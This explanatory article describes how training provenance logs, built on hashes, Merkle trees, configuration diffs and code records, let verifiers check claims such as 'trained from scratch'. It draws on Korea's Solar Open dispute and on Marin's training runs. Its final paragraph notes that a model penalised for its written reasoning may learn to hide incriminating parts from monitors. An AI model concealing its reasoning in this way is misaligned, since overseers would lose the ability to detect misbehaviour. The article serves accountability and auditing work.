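# Which Events in a Training Run a Provenance Log Must Record

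## What is a training provenance log, and who would need one?

A training provenance log is an append-only record of the events that shaped an AI model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. The trainer (the organisation that runs the training) normally writes the log during the run. The log lets a verifier later check a provenance claim, which is a statement about how the trainer made the model, such as "trained from scratch" or "not trained on dataset X". The verifier may be a customer, an auditor, a court, a regulator, or a competitor who doubts the claim.

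Engineers already keep much of the information a provenance log would need, because they use it to find faults in a run. But their records can be weak evidence for outsiders, as a dispute in South Korea in early 2026 illustrates.

### The dispute over Solar Open 100B

Upstage, a start-up in Seoul, trained the language model Solar Open 100B for a government programme that supported five teams in building national AI models. The science ministry wanted models whose makers had done everything themselves, from design to pre-training (the long first phase of training). Digital Today reports that the ministry's definition excluded foreign models that had only been fine-tuned, or given some further training.

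On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, the head of another start-up, Sionic AI, published an analysis concluding that Solar Open derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to KoreaTechDesk, Ko pointed to a cosine similarity of 96.8 per cent between the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which are scaling factors that keep the values passing through each layer in a stable range. Other accusations concerned the tokenizer, which cuts text into units, and the model's code and licence notices.

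Digital Today reports that Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, answered the next day before about 70 people from industry and government and some 2,000 livestream viewers. He showed logs from three months of training, copies of the model saved at different points in the run, and loss curves, which plot the model's prediction error over time. The error started high and fell gradually while scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose. A model trained from random weights should show this pattern, whereas a fine-tuned copy of a finished model would normally start with a low error.

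Kim's other argument was statistical and doesn't depend on any of those records. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers, treated as arrows, point in the same direction. LayerNorm factors are mostly positive and close to a common value, so almost any two models score high. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although one rises where the other falls. Subtracting each list's average before calculating cosine similarity gives the Pearson correlation, which is −1 for these lists.

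Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, the accuser's own reanalysis, applied this correction and found a correlation of about 0.01 between Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air. The correlation with GLM-4.5-Air was about 1.0 for INTELLECT-3, which was fine-tuned from it, and about 0.02 for Microsoft's independently developed Phi model. By 3 January Ko had apologised and the science minister had praised both sides for the debate, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

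Onlookers could conclude without relying on Upstage's word that the accusation had lost its main evidence, since the weights of all these models are public and anyone can repeat the calculation. It is less clear whether Upstage had disproved the accusation. Sionic AI concedes in its reanalysis that LayerNorm alone cannot show whether one model derives from another, because the factors it compared make up less than 0.0002 per cent of Solar Open. Kim put the disputed share at 0.0004 per cent and argued that the other 99.9996 per cent was completely different. That does not follow, because the figure shows only how little of the model the accusation covered.

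So the case for "from scratch" rested on the logs and checkpoints, and the audience had to trust that these records dated from the months of training, that Upstage had left nothing out, and that the run shown on screen had produced the model offered for download. The press accounts describe a presentation with questions, but no outsider recomputing anything from the files. The timing does count in Upstage's favour, since it is hard to see how anyone could fabricate three months of checkpoints for a model of this size overnight. But a trainer who had planned from the start to pass off a derivative model as original would have had those three months to prepare false records.

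Upstage could have narrowed the gap by publishing fingerprints of its records during the run. It apparently did not, since no account of the dispute mentions any. Weights & Biases' *How Upstage proved the origin of their leading AI model*, a marketing case study by the company whose software tracked the experiments, calls the records "verifiable and time-stamped" but describes no fingerprint published before the accusation. Timestamps from an outside supplier's system are probably worth more than dates on files that Upstage alone controls, but the onlooker still has to trust the supplier.

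### Steps, training state and checkpoints

A training run consists of a very large number of nearly identical steps. In each step, the training program takes a batch of text and has the model predict each next token (a word or part of a word). It measures the error, calculates a small correction to each weight that would reduce it, and adjusts the weights accordingly. The optimizer, the algorithm that sets the size of the adjustments, keeps running averages of past corrections and uses them in the next step.

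The weights alone are therefore not enough to continue a run exactly. The full training state comprises the weights, the optimizer's averages, the position in the data, and the state of the random-number generator. One step then looks like this:

S(t+1) = F( S(t), B(t), C(t) )

Here S(t) is the training state before step t, B(t) is the batch of data, and C(t) is everything else that affects the calculation, namely settings, code and hardware. The trainer starts from an initial state S(0) and applies F repeatedly, often hundreds of thousands of times.

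Many provenance claims can be expressed in these symbols. "Not trained on dataset X" is a claim about every B(t), so a single undisclosed batch containing data from X makes it false. "From scratch" requires that the weights in S(0) were random and that nobody swapped in another model's weights during training.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state, or of the weights alone, at one step. Trainers save checkpoints mainly so they can restart after a crash. Each step overwrites the previous state, so the states between checkpoints are lost.

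### Fixing a record in time

The tools for dating and protecting such records are older than large AI models. The basic one is the hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file. The common formula SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and changing a single bit to make the word "Hello" produces a hash that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a matching hash is very strong evidence that two files are identical.

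A digital signature ties a hash to a person or organisation. The signer computes it with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. The signature shows who vouched for a record but not when, because a trainer can backdate a file before signing it.

Proving when a file or log entry existed requires a commitment, which is a published hash that fixes the content now and lets others check it when the owner reveals it later. If Upstage had published the hash of a checkpoint in one month and shown the checkpoint in a later month, anyone could have confirmed that the file existed at the earlier date, even though it had stayed private in between. If the content is easy to guess, the trainer also needs to add a long random string before hashing and reveal it together with the content. Otherwise, for a line such as "learning rate 0.0003", an outsider could hash a few hundred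 plausible values and see which one matches.

A training run produces many records, and an append-only log links them. In its simplest form, each new entry contains the hash of the previous one. If someone changes the fifth entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the sixth. Correcting the sixth changes its hash too, so every later entry must also be corrected. A trainer who controls the whole chain can do this in seconds, so the log protects against tampering only if outsiders saved the latest hash before the change. They must also compare their copies, or the trainer could give different people different histories.

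Transparency.dev's *Trust your data with a tamper-evident log*, a page from a community that promotes such logs, lists uses from software packages to the commands administrators run on servers. It also warns that people often put everything into the log without deciding what is important to record or who will check it.

With a simple chain, the verifier may have to go through many entries to check one. A Merkle tree avoids this. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, the Merkle root. Suppose a log has four items: A, a configuration file; B, a code version; C, a list of data files; and D, a checkpoint. With H for the hash formula and ‖ for joining two strings:

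- a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C), d = H(D)
- ab = H(a ‖ b), cd = H(c ‖ d)
- root = H(ab ‖ cd)

The trainer publishes only the root. Later, a verifier asks to see C, the list of data files, and wants to confirm that it is the one in the log. The trainer hands over C with two neighbouring hashes, d and ab, which together are called an inclusion proof. The verifier hashes C to get c, hashes c with d to get cd, then hashes ab with cd and checks that the result matches the published root.

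As a small example, the pair-hash can be replaced with a toy rule, "the last two digits of 3x + 7y", which would be useless for security. If a, b, c and d are 12, 47, 85 and 31, then ab is 65 (from 365), cd is 72 (from 472), and the root is 99 (from 699). The verifier receives C, 31 and 65. They hash C to get 85, combine 85 with 31 to get 72, and combine 65 with 72 to get 99, which matches the published root. If the trainer had altered C so that its hash became 86, the verifier would have got 75 and then 20, and the mismatch with the published root would have exposed the change.

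The verifier in this example never sees A, B or D, which matters when those items are trade secrets. The proof grows by only one hash each time the log doubles in size, so for a log of about a million entries it needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A related proof shows that today's tree contains yesterday's tree unchanged, with new entries only at the end.

Logs of this kind are called tamper-evident. They show that nobody altered the entries after the root was published, but not that the entries were true or complete when the trainer wrote them. Regularly published roots would have let Upstage's audience date the records. A dishonest trainer could still have committed to a sham run, but would have had to invent its history month by month, before knowing what an accuser would ask, and keep every later record consistent with it.

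### Why the record has to come from the run itself

People can often verify where ordinary software came from without a log of its build, the process that turns source code into a program. If the developers have made the build reproducible, a sceptic can run the same source through the same tools and compare the hash of the result with that of the published program. A match shows that the published program came from that source.

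Training rarely allows that. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, argue that nobody can reproduce trained weights bit for bit, so a hash can't be used to check whether the stated procedure produced a checkpoint. This is partly because computers round after every addition, so the order of additions affects the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. When thousands of chips add up their results in varying order, many such differences arise and carry over from each training step to the next. The claim is probably too strong as a general rule, since engineers can force a fixed order, though this usually slows training. But the sceptic would also need the same data in the same sequence, the same code, and every change that staff made during the run.

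Few verifiers could pay to repeat a training run on the scale of MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model Microsoft presented in June 2026. Microsoft trained the base model on about 8,000 Nvidia GB200 processors, with 30 trillion tokens in the main phase and 3.55 trillion more after it. Replay is cheaper. The verifier runs a recorded stretch again to see whether it gives the recorded result, but this works only if the trainer saved the training state at the start of the stretch. No one can work backwards from the finished weights to a full list of the batches that went into them. If the trainer did not make a record during the run, usually no one can make it afterwards.

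### What trainers claim

The Korean programme shows how much the wording of a claim matters. Its minimum condition for "from scratch" was that a team initialise the weights and then train them itself. A committee of ten outside experts read the teams' technical reports and training log files, and on 15 January 2026 the ministry announced that Upstage had passed.

Naver Cloud, a far larger company, failed. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026) reports the ministry's explanation that Naver had used unchanged weights from an existing open model for its video and audio encoders, the components that turn such input into numbers. Naver had disclosed this in its technical report. The committee could hold Naver to that disclosure, but the case doesn't show whether it would have caught a team that had not disclosed such reuse.

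In Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*, Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University argues that the rights to modify and operate a model matter more than where its weights came from. Someone checking for those rights would look mainly at licences and have less use for a training log.

Other claims concern what the model learned from. Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, states that Microsoft trained the model from scratch and "without distillation from third-party models". Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. It can leave no copied weights behind, so a comparison like Sionic AI's would not detect it. The claim covers only third-party models, because Microsoft did use self-distillation, which trains on outputs from its own models. The report also states that the pre-training data contains no text that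 Microsoft generated with language models, and that the company tried to remove AI-generated content from what it collected. People have posted other models' answers on the web, and no filter is likely to catch them all, so the claim is best read as a denial of deliberate distillation. To check even that, a verifier would need a complete account of the training data, including the data used in later phases.

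"From scratch" has limits here too, because Microsoft used an existing tokenizer, o200k_base, which its report credits to OpenAI. Microsoft presents this choice as a matter of convenience. In the Korean dispute, by contrast, Solar Open was accused of borrowing its tokenizer, and Kim replied that only 41 per cent of its vocabulary also appeared in the other model's.

In August 2026, during the Korean programme's second round, the claim that a trainer had left out a particular dataset became contentious. Critics suspected teams of training their models to do well on the benchmarks that decided part of their score. The Korean journalist 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토*, reports that a US data company had offered to raise particular scores for participants. The ministry replied that Artificial Analysis, the firm behind one of the benchmarks, had found no evidence of systematic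 memorisation. People in the industry objected that the firm receives only a model's answers, which can hardly establish which data or methods a team used.

Trainers also make claims about procedure, such as that they held licences for certain data, applied particular safety training, or are selling the same model that passed an evaluation. The last claim is the easiest to check, provided the evaluator kept a hash of the weights it tested and the verifier can obtain the weights now in use. Checking the others depends on what the trainer chose to record during the run.

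## Which events change a model during a real training run?

Few trainers publish what went wrong during a run. Marin, an open-source project that began at Stanford University, publishes its code, data and experiment logs, including logs of failed attempts. In 2025 it trained Marin 32B, a language model with 32 billion weights. The team starts a run with a reasonable recipe, expecting to adjust it as results come in. According to *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the team's article on the Google Open Source Blog, one researcher kept the run going on most days.

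### The Marin 32B run

Marin's retrospective on the run dates events by training step rather than by calendar date. The earliest calendar date comes from *Tootsie 32B*, a progress page that the team created on 30 April 2025, after the run had started. The run used four groups of v5p TPUs, which are Google's AI chips. These were preemptible, so Google could take them back at short notice, and spare capacity became scarce. At step 18,500 the team went down to three groups and reduced the batch from 8,192 to 7,680 text sequences, because 8,192 isn't divisible by three. At step 21,010 it moved to a reserved group of older v4 chips and returned to the larger batch, which holds about 33.6 million tokens.

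Loss spikes (sudden jumps in the model's prediction error) occurred more often than in Marin's earlier 8B model. At about step 56,400, the team lowered the cap on the gradient, the raw correction signal computed from each batch, from 1.0 to 0.2. At step 72,233, it added a filter that shrinks weight updates much larger than the recent average. It also added a rule that skips such updates altogether. The team then accidentally switched the filter off from about step 74,000 to step 80,000, a span of some 200 billion tokens. Marin thinks this mistake may have contributed to the worse instability in that period.

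Around step 80,000 the loss spiked and did not return to its old level. In a note on the spikes begun on 25 June, Marin's team mentions trying to skip the step that had caused the trouble. The team also tried rebuilding the optimizer state outside the run, which it called "necromancy". It inserted the history of updates from the last good checkpoint so that the filter would have an average to compare against. Gradients stayed steady for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned. Switching from AdamW, the standard optimizer, to the newer Muon also helped only briefly. The team discarded all these diagnostic runs and went back to the checkpoint at step 80,000.

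Marin stopped the loss spikes by switching from the Llama architecture to the Qwen3 architecture, which differs only in having QK-Norm, and loading its own weights from step 80,000 into it. QK-Norm rescales the numbers a model compares to determine how much each earlier token matters for the next one, which keeps those numbers from growing too large. After the switch, the loss rose, recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and did not spike again.

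At step 160,000 the team began the cooldown, the last phase of the run. In this phase it gradually lowered the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and added higher-quality data. The first attempt, Bison, ran for 32,000 steps and had two faults.

The first was that the training data included test questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. The team had already changed its code to drop the file, but the cluster still held a cached copy of the older data. Bison scored 54.7 per cent, about 22 points below the weakest comparison model. The contamination seems to have lowered the score, rather than raising it as contamination usually does, because the questions in the training data had a different format from those in the standard test.

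The second fault was in the shuffling. To find which item to read at position x, the program calculated

p(x) = (a·x + b) mod N

where N is the number of items and a and b are fixed whole numbers. If a and N have no common factor, every item comes up exactly once, and the program doesn't have to store the order. But suppose that N is 1,000, a is 3, b is 0, and the items are sorted by source. The first 100 items are then numbers 0, 3, 6 and so on up to 297, all from the first third of the data. Near step 190,000 Bison's training loss shifted as if someone had changed the data mix, though nobody had, while the loss on separate validation text stayed the same.

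Marin returned to step 160,000 and ran a second cooldown, Mantis, with a better shuffle and different mathematics data. At about step 174,000 it also added a collection of Python code. The GSM8K score rose to 69.1 per cent, although the new data may account for part of the gain. Mantis became the released model. Marin's model card lists a total of 6.437 trillion training tokens, which excludes the diagnostic runs and Bison's 1.07 trillion tokens.

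Marin now screens its data more systematically. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) reports that the project removes every document that shares 13 consecutive words with benchmark answers. A reworded copy of a test question could still get through.

### Common and uncommon events

Much of this had already happened in the smaller Marin 8B run, which Marin's retrospective divides into five phases, none of them planned. The team moved from v5e to v4 chips, enlarged the batch, raised the learning rate and changed the data several times. After a first cooldown, it found that it had more time, so it raised the learning rate again and continued training. Partway through the run, it also discovered and corrected outdated settings for the rotary embeddings, which encode each token's position in the text. Marin's *Tootsie 8B phoenix cooldown ("starling")* also mentions a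 rollback, in which the final run restarted from a slightly earlier checkpoint because the operator had "messed" up the previous attempt.

Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) state in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that Arcee AI's Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion weights, completed training with no loss spikes. The first few attempts had failed. Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, and in those attempts the load became so uneven that some sub-networks collapsed. The team made six changes at once and had no time to find out which ones helped. During the successful run, it increased the batch size after 4.9 trillion tokens, introduced a new way of mixing documents before the third data phase, upgraded the PyTorch software library, and restarted after faults in its graphics processors.

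Even an uneventful run has changes to record. In September 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) described the training of Marin's 535-billion-parameter model as going "almost boringly well". The model finished pre-training on 5 November, and *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) marks five changes on its loss curve. One changed how the chips divide the work, two changed the data, and two lengthened the text the model reads at once.

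The data and the use of hardware changed in all four runs. Three runs included a rollback or an abandoned attempt. Only Marin 32B had a rebuilt optimizer state and an architecture change that kept the old weights. Four runs by unusually candid trainers can't establish how common such events are elsewhere, but a log format that couldn't record them would have been inadequate for at least one of these runs.

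### Which record each part of a step needs

The equation S(t+1) = F( S(t), B(t), C(t) ) puts settings, code and hardware into the single term C(t). To see which records a log needs, it helps to write them separately:

(w′, s′) = f(w, s, d; c, r, h)

Here w stands for the weights before the step, s for the optimizer state, d for the data batch, f for the code, c for the configuration, r for the random choices, and h for the numerical behaviour of the hardware. The step produces new weights w′ and a new optimizer state s′.

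A verifier who has the right data and the right weights can still compute the wrong update if the optimizer state or a setting is missing. Take a model with a single weight w = 1.0 and optimizer state s = 0.2. The code calculates s′ = 0.9s + g and then w′ = w − 0.1s′, where g is the gradient from the batch and 0.1 is the learning rate. If g = 0.5, then s′ = 0.68 and w′ = 0.932. If the trainer restarts from the weight alone, with s = 0, the same batch gives w′ = 0.95. If the trainer keeps the old optimizer state but caps the gradient at 0.2, the result is 0.962.

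The parts of the equation call for these records:

- **Weights and optimizer state (w, s):** the hash of a checkpoint that holds the full training state. For Marin 32B this includes the history of the filter that shrinks large updates, since the next update can depend on it.
- **Data (d):** a manifest of the files with their hashes, and the rule that fixes their order. The better shuffle in Mantis would have produced different weights even from identical files.
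- **Code (f):** the exact version of the training program and of the libraries it uses. Trinity Large changed PyTorch versions during its run.
- **Configuration (c):** the initial settings and a diff for every later change, including accidental ones.
- **Randomness (r):** the seeds, which are the starting numbers for the random-number generators, and the generators' state at each full checkpoint.
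- **Hardware (h):** the type and arrangement of the chips, because these can affect rounding.

A record of the code cannot replace a record of the data. Marin's code excluded the GSM8K test file during the Bison cooldown, but the training program read a cached copy, so a verifier who checked only the code would have cleared a contaminated run. This can happen because, according to Marin's documentation, its tools skip any data-preparation step that has already succeeded unless someone forces them to repeat it. Hashes of the files the training program read would have exposed the cached copy.

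Trinity Large had a similar problem with its settings. The team planned to use z-loss, a small penalty that keeps a model's output scores from growing too large, with a weight of 0.0001, but Sirovatka and colleagues explain that a bug set the weight to 0. The team added the penalty partway through the run with a weight of 0.000001, because larger values destabilised the model. A log that copied only the settings file would have shown a penalty that wasn't there, so the training program should also record the values it uses in its calculations.

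### Events outside the equation

The equation covers ordinary training steps, but operators can also change the state between steps or combine states in ways no single step would produce.

In a rollback, the trainer abandons the current state and continues from an earlier checkpoint. The log must identify that checkpoint by its hash, because a step number can be ambiguous. Marin 32B has two different states at step 170,000, one from Bison and one from Mantis.

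A verifier can work out some skipped batches without a log entry. Marin's automatic rule for skipping large updates is part of the code, so a verifier with the right code, settings and training state can work out when it applied. But these don't show whether an operator skipped a batch by hand. If the log doesn't record a manual skip, a verifier who replays that part of the run will train on a batch that the original run left out.

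Edited or transplanted weights matter most for the claim that a model was trained "from scratch". Even an innocent edit could easily arouse suspicion, as the QK-Norm change shows. Marin writes that it "switched to Qwen3 32B", which is also the name of a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The retrospective explains that Marin adopted the design and kept its own weights. To confirm this, a verifier would need the checkpoint from before the switch, the code that converted it, and the hash of the converted state. Repeating the conversion would take little compute because it mostly copies numbers from one file to another and requires no training.

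Trainers sometimes merge checkpoints by averaging their weights. A merged state has two or more parents, and nobody can recover them from the result, because 0.8 and 1.0 average to 0.9, but so do 0.7 and 1.1. The log must therefore list every parent and its share. Marin kept a running average of its 8B model's weights to monitor progress, and at first it got the direction of the averaging wrong. This distorted some early evaluations but not the trained weights, because training never used the average. If a trainer releases averaged weights, the averaging becomes part of the model's history.

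Dropped branches leave nothing in the released weights, but they can influence what the trainer does next. Bison's poor GSM8K score led Marin to discover that it had trained on test questions, and then to change the data mix. Whether a log must record such branches depends on the claim being checked. To check that the released model did not learn from Bison's data, a verifier needs proof that Mantis started from the checkpoint at step 160,000. A verifier checking how much training the project took also needs a record of the discarded work, since Bison alone adds 17 per cent to the official token count. A list of failed attempts also helps readers interpret a statement such as "zero loss spikes".

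### A test for completeness

Together, these requirements mean that a log is complete if every state after the initial one is reached by a recorded transition from an earlier recorded state, or from several such states if it was made by merging. The log must also record how the trainer produced the initial state.

A transition can cover many steps, such as "steps 21,010 to 40,000 with this code, these settings and this data order", if nothing else changed. The entry must be specific enough for a verifier to repeat the transition or check it some other way. An entry of only "weights edited by hand" would connect two states without ruling out that the second came from another company's model.

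The verifier starts with the released weights and works back to the random weights at step 0, asking where each state came from. The table applies this method to Marin 32B, using only the retrospective. Marin's public code and tracking logs may well fill many of the gaps the retrospective leaves.

| Point in the run | Record that links the states | Missing from the retrospective |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | Code and seed for the random weights | The seed |
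| Steps 18,500 and 21,010 | New chips and batch size | Code versions |
| About step 56,400, and step 72,233 | New limits on gradients and updates | Exact step of the first change; start of the skipping rule |
| About steps 74,000 to 80,000 | Update filter switched off | Exact start and end |
| Step 80,000, failed repairs | Start of each branch; the rebuilt optimizer state | Exact length of each branch; hash of the rebuilt state |
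| Step 80,000, QK-Norm | Earlier checkpoint and conversion code | What happened to the optimizer state |
| Step 160,000, Bison | Files read and their order | Hashes of the cached files |
| Step 160,000, Mantis | Return to the earlier checkpoint; new files and shuffle | Hash of the checkpoint; keys for the shuffle |
| About step 174,000 | Addition of Python code to the data | Exact step |
| Step 192,000 | Link from the last state to the published model | Hash of the final weights |

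A verifier who wants to repeat the run needs the exact step number, although an approximate one is enough for a reader who wants to learn from it. Turning the filter off 500 steps too early could change an update, and every later state would then differ.

The gap at the QK-Norm switch is easier to fill. According to Marin's note on the spikes, the team kept the optimizer state, which the retrospective doesn't mention. But QK-Norm normally adds a few new weights, and the old optimizer state can't contain averages for them, so the log would need to record their starting values.

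According to Marin's model card, the label "main" currently refers to Mantis. The team could later move that label to other files, so a verifier would need a hash of the final weights to know which files the history describes.

Working back from the released model can expose a gap in that model's ancestry, but not a separate branch that the trainer never mentioned. To find such a branch, the verifier would need other evidence, such as a record of what the trainer's chips were used for over time. Marin's *Tootsie 8B cooldown v1 ("monumental-jellyfish")* has a visible gap in its ancestry. According to a notice on the page, the list of earlier runs includes some from a private project, which the page cannot display. A verifier who had only that page could not trace the model back through those runs.

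### Why the time of recording matters

Marin's accounts differ in small ways, although nobody seems to have had a reason to mislead. The progress page from spring 2025 puts the reduced batch at about 25 million tokens, while the retrospective puts it at about 31 million, a difference of 16 billion tokens over the 2,510 steps in question. According to the team's note on the spikes, the model caught up about 6.5 billion tokens after the QK-Norm switch, but the retrospective gives 10 billion. The team wrote in its article for Google Open Source Blog that it set out to build the model "starting in June", though the progress page shows the run under way in April. The 8B retrospective, which includes a note that it "may contain minor inaccuracies", lists the same batch increase as 50 per cent in one place and threefold in another.

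People misremember, round their figures, or describe a plan they later changed. If the training program had logged the batch size at step 18,500, its value would not be in doubt.

Deliberate deception is a harder problem. Someone who writes a record after seeing the result can choose a history to suit it. Suppose a trainer's data includes a benchmark's test questions and its model, unlike Bison, scores very well on that benchmark. If the trainer has to list its data files only when critics ask, it has a strong reason to leave out the file with the questions. If it had committed to the hashes of all its files before the cooldown, it would have had to decide whether to hide that file before knowing how the model would score or whether anyone would be suspicious.

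A record is stronger evidence if the trainer commits to it before knowing the outcome than if the trainer writes it afterwards. The trainer should commit to the code, settings, data and seeds at the start of each stretch of training, and to the hash of the resulting checkpoint before evaluating it. It should register each branch when it starts, because it might otherwise run ten branches and report only the best. It should also log any rollback or manual edit before training resumes.

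Marin already follows this rule for predictions. Hall reports that an earlier model with 129 billion parameters finished within 1 per cent of the loss the team had predicted. Open Athena, the organisation that now houses Marin, announced the 535-billion-parameter run in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The announcement points to a public prediction of the model's benchmark score, made during training. Such a prediction deserves more credit than a curve fitted to the finished run, though it is evidence of how well the team can forecast rather than of where the weights came from.

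Committing to a record early doesn't make it true. Before Bison, Marin could have committed in good faith to a false statement that its data excluded the GSM8K test file. The commitment also needs a date that the trainer can't change. The page with Marin's note on the spikes shows a creation date of 25 June and a last edit on 7 October, so readers can't tell which sentences date from June. A hash published in June would have let readers check an early copy.

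## What do configuration diffs and code commits let a verifier check?

A verifier needs the settings and code that the trainer used for a recorded stretch of training in order to repeat it. Trainers already keep configuration files, which list the settings, and use a version-control system such as Git, which stores each saved version of the source code. These records show what the engineers meant to run, which can differ from what actually ran.

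### The settings in force

When an engineer starts a run, the training program assembles its settings from several places. It begins with default values in its own code and libraries, so a setting has a value even if the configuration file never mentions it. Values from the configuration file replace some of these defaults, and options typed on the command line replace others. Environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to a program, can change the settings again.

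If a configuration file doesn't mention TF32, for example, a verifier can't tell from it which arithmetic the run used. TF32 is a faster, less precise format that Nvidia chips since 2020 can use to multiply 32-bit matrices. PyTorch, a software library that many trainers use, used it for this by default from version 1.7 to version 1.11 and stopped in version 1.12. A trainer's code can turn the format on or off, but setting the environment variable NVIDIA_TF32_OVERRIDE to 0 turns it off whatever the code requests.

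The log therefore needs the resolved settings, the complete list of values after the program has combined all these sources. The program itself should write this list at the start of the run, including the environment variables that affect the calculation.

After that, the log needs a configuration diff for every change. Suppose an operator lowers the learning rate of an invented run after step 40,000. The entry might look like this:

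```
entry            1482
branch           main
takes effect     step 40,001
starting state   9c1e...  (full training state after step 40,000)
change           optimizer.learning_rate: 0.0003 -> 0.0002
origin           live change
settings before  51aa...
settings after   e07b...
container        77d0...  (unchanged)
previous entry   3fd2...
```

The short codes stand for hashes. To check the entry, a verifier takes the earlier list of settings, replaces the learning rate, hashes the new list and compares the result with e07b. If the operator had also changed the gradient cap but logged only the learning rate, the two hashes would differ. The check works only if the program calculated e07b from the values it was using and always writes the list in the same order.

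The entry gives the first step with the new value because "changed at step 40,000" could mean that the change came before or after that step. In the earlier one-weight example, halving the learning rate one step too early would have given a weight of 0.966 instead of 0.932. An automatic diff would also have recorded the exact steps at which Marin's team accidentally switched off its update filter and later turned it back on.

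Some changes affect a value that the diff doesn't mention. Many runs lower the learning rate on a schedule, for example

learning rate at step t = peak × (1 − t/T)

where T is the planned number of steps. With a peak of 0.0003 and T = 100,000, the learning rate at step 50,000 is 0.00015. If the trainer extends the run to 200,000 steps at that point, the learning rate jumps to 0.000225. The diff shows a change to the length of the run, so someone searching the log for changes to the learning rate would miss it. The program should also record the value it applies, at regular intervals and whenever any setting changes.

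A verifier with a complete series of diffs can test some provenance claims directly. Training programs usually have a setting for the starting checkpoint. If that setting is empty at step 0 and no later entry loads weights from outside the run, the recorded settings are consistent with training from scratch. The settings also list the data sources and each one's share of the mix.

Configuration diffs and code commits are weaker evidence about data, because a setting typically gives a file's location, and someone can change the file without changing the setting. The programs that collect and prepare data also have settings. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a new rule for routing data, or for retrying failed downloads, can change what a dataset contains even when the training code and the original sources stay the same. A log that covers only the training program's settings would not record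 the new rule.

### Three ways to record the code

Settings have an effect only through the code that uses them, so a verifier needs the code to find bugs that stop a setting from working as planned. For example, no configuration diff could have revealed the bug that switched off a planned penalty in Trinity Large.

The simplest record is a Git commit identifier. Git computes it by hashing a snapshot of the source files, a short message, the author and date, and the identifiers of the preceding commits. Once the identifier is in the log, the trainer can't substitute different source code without the verifier noticing.

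An engineer can edit a file and start the run without committing the edit. If the log records only the commit identifier, it will then point the verifier to code that never ran. The program that launches the run can either refuse to start when there are uncommitted edits or log those edits along with the commit.

Most of the code in a run also comes from other people. Cesarano and Monperrus studied 48 open-source projects that AI developers commonly use. These projects have 4,664 direct dependencies, and including indirect dependencies brings the total to 11,508 packages. All of this code comes to about 392 million lines. The set includes software for collecting data and serving finished models, so one training run would use less. Even so, the trainer's own commit would cover only a small part of the code involved. A list of exact package versions and their hashes helps if the trainer installed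 from it.

A container image packages a program with its libraries and most of the operating-system files it needs. Its digest is a hash computed from all of these contents, so changing any of them changes the digest. The log must record the digest because engineers often refer to an image by a tag such as "latest", which they can move to another image. If the trainer copied its source code into the image, the digest also covers uncommitted edits.

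The image digest doesn't cover anything the program downloads after it starts, or folders that the trainer attaches from outside. It also doesn't normally cover the driver, which passes instructions to the graphics processors, because the driver usually comes from the host machine. A human reader can learn very little from a digest alone. To connect it with readable source code, a verifier must either rebuild the image from the commit and get the same digest, or trust an attestation, which is a signed statement that a particular commit produced the image.

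The most specific of the three records is a hash of the compiled update program. Libraries such as JAX can turn one training step into a self-contained list of mathematical operations, whose inputs are the weights, the optimizer state and the data batch. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) hash this program and rerun it on randomly chosen steps. The program has no hidden state, so environment variables and uncommitted edits can affect its calculations only by changing the program, which also changes the hash. A verifier who examined Trinity Large's compiled program would have found the penalty missing or multiplied by zero.

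This hash changes often. A different batch size usually requires a new program, so Marin's switch to a smaller batch would have produced a new hash even if nobody had touched the source code. The log must therefore give the range of steps each hash covers. Another compiler then translates the list of operations into instructions for a particular chip, and it may reorder additions, which can change the rounding. The trainer can hash the translated version instead, but that hash applies only to one type of chip.

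| Record | What a match excludes | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Git commit | Later changes to the trainer's source code | Uncommitted edits, libraries, compiler, driver |
| Container digest | Different libraries or program files inside the image | Downloads after the start, attached folders, settings, driver |
| Hash of the update program | Any change to the mathematical operations in a step | Data preparation, reward code, changes between steps, final translation for the chip |

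A match in the table means that the verifier has the same item the trainer logged. It doesn't establish that the trainer ran that item, but a replay can test this.

A log should contain all three records because an auditor needs the source code to understand a penalty, the container to investigate a faulty library, and the update program to repeat a step.

### Code that decides the reward

After pre-training, trainers commonly use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an update to the model makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a set of software tests, a search for certain words, or another language model. The update program receives the score as a number, so the program's hash can stay the same when the trainer changes how the grader calculates the score.

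This matters because several AI companies' safety work depends on the claim that they did not train on the model's written reasoning. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and people monitor that text for signs of misbehaviour. If training penalises what the model writes there, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts.

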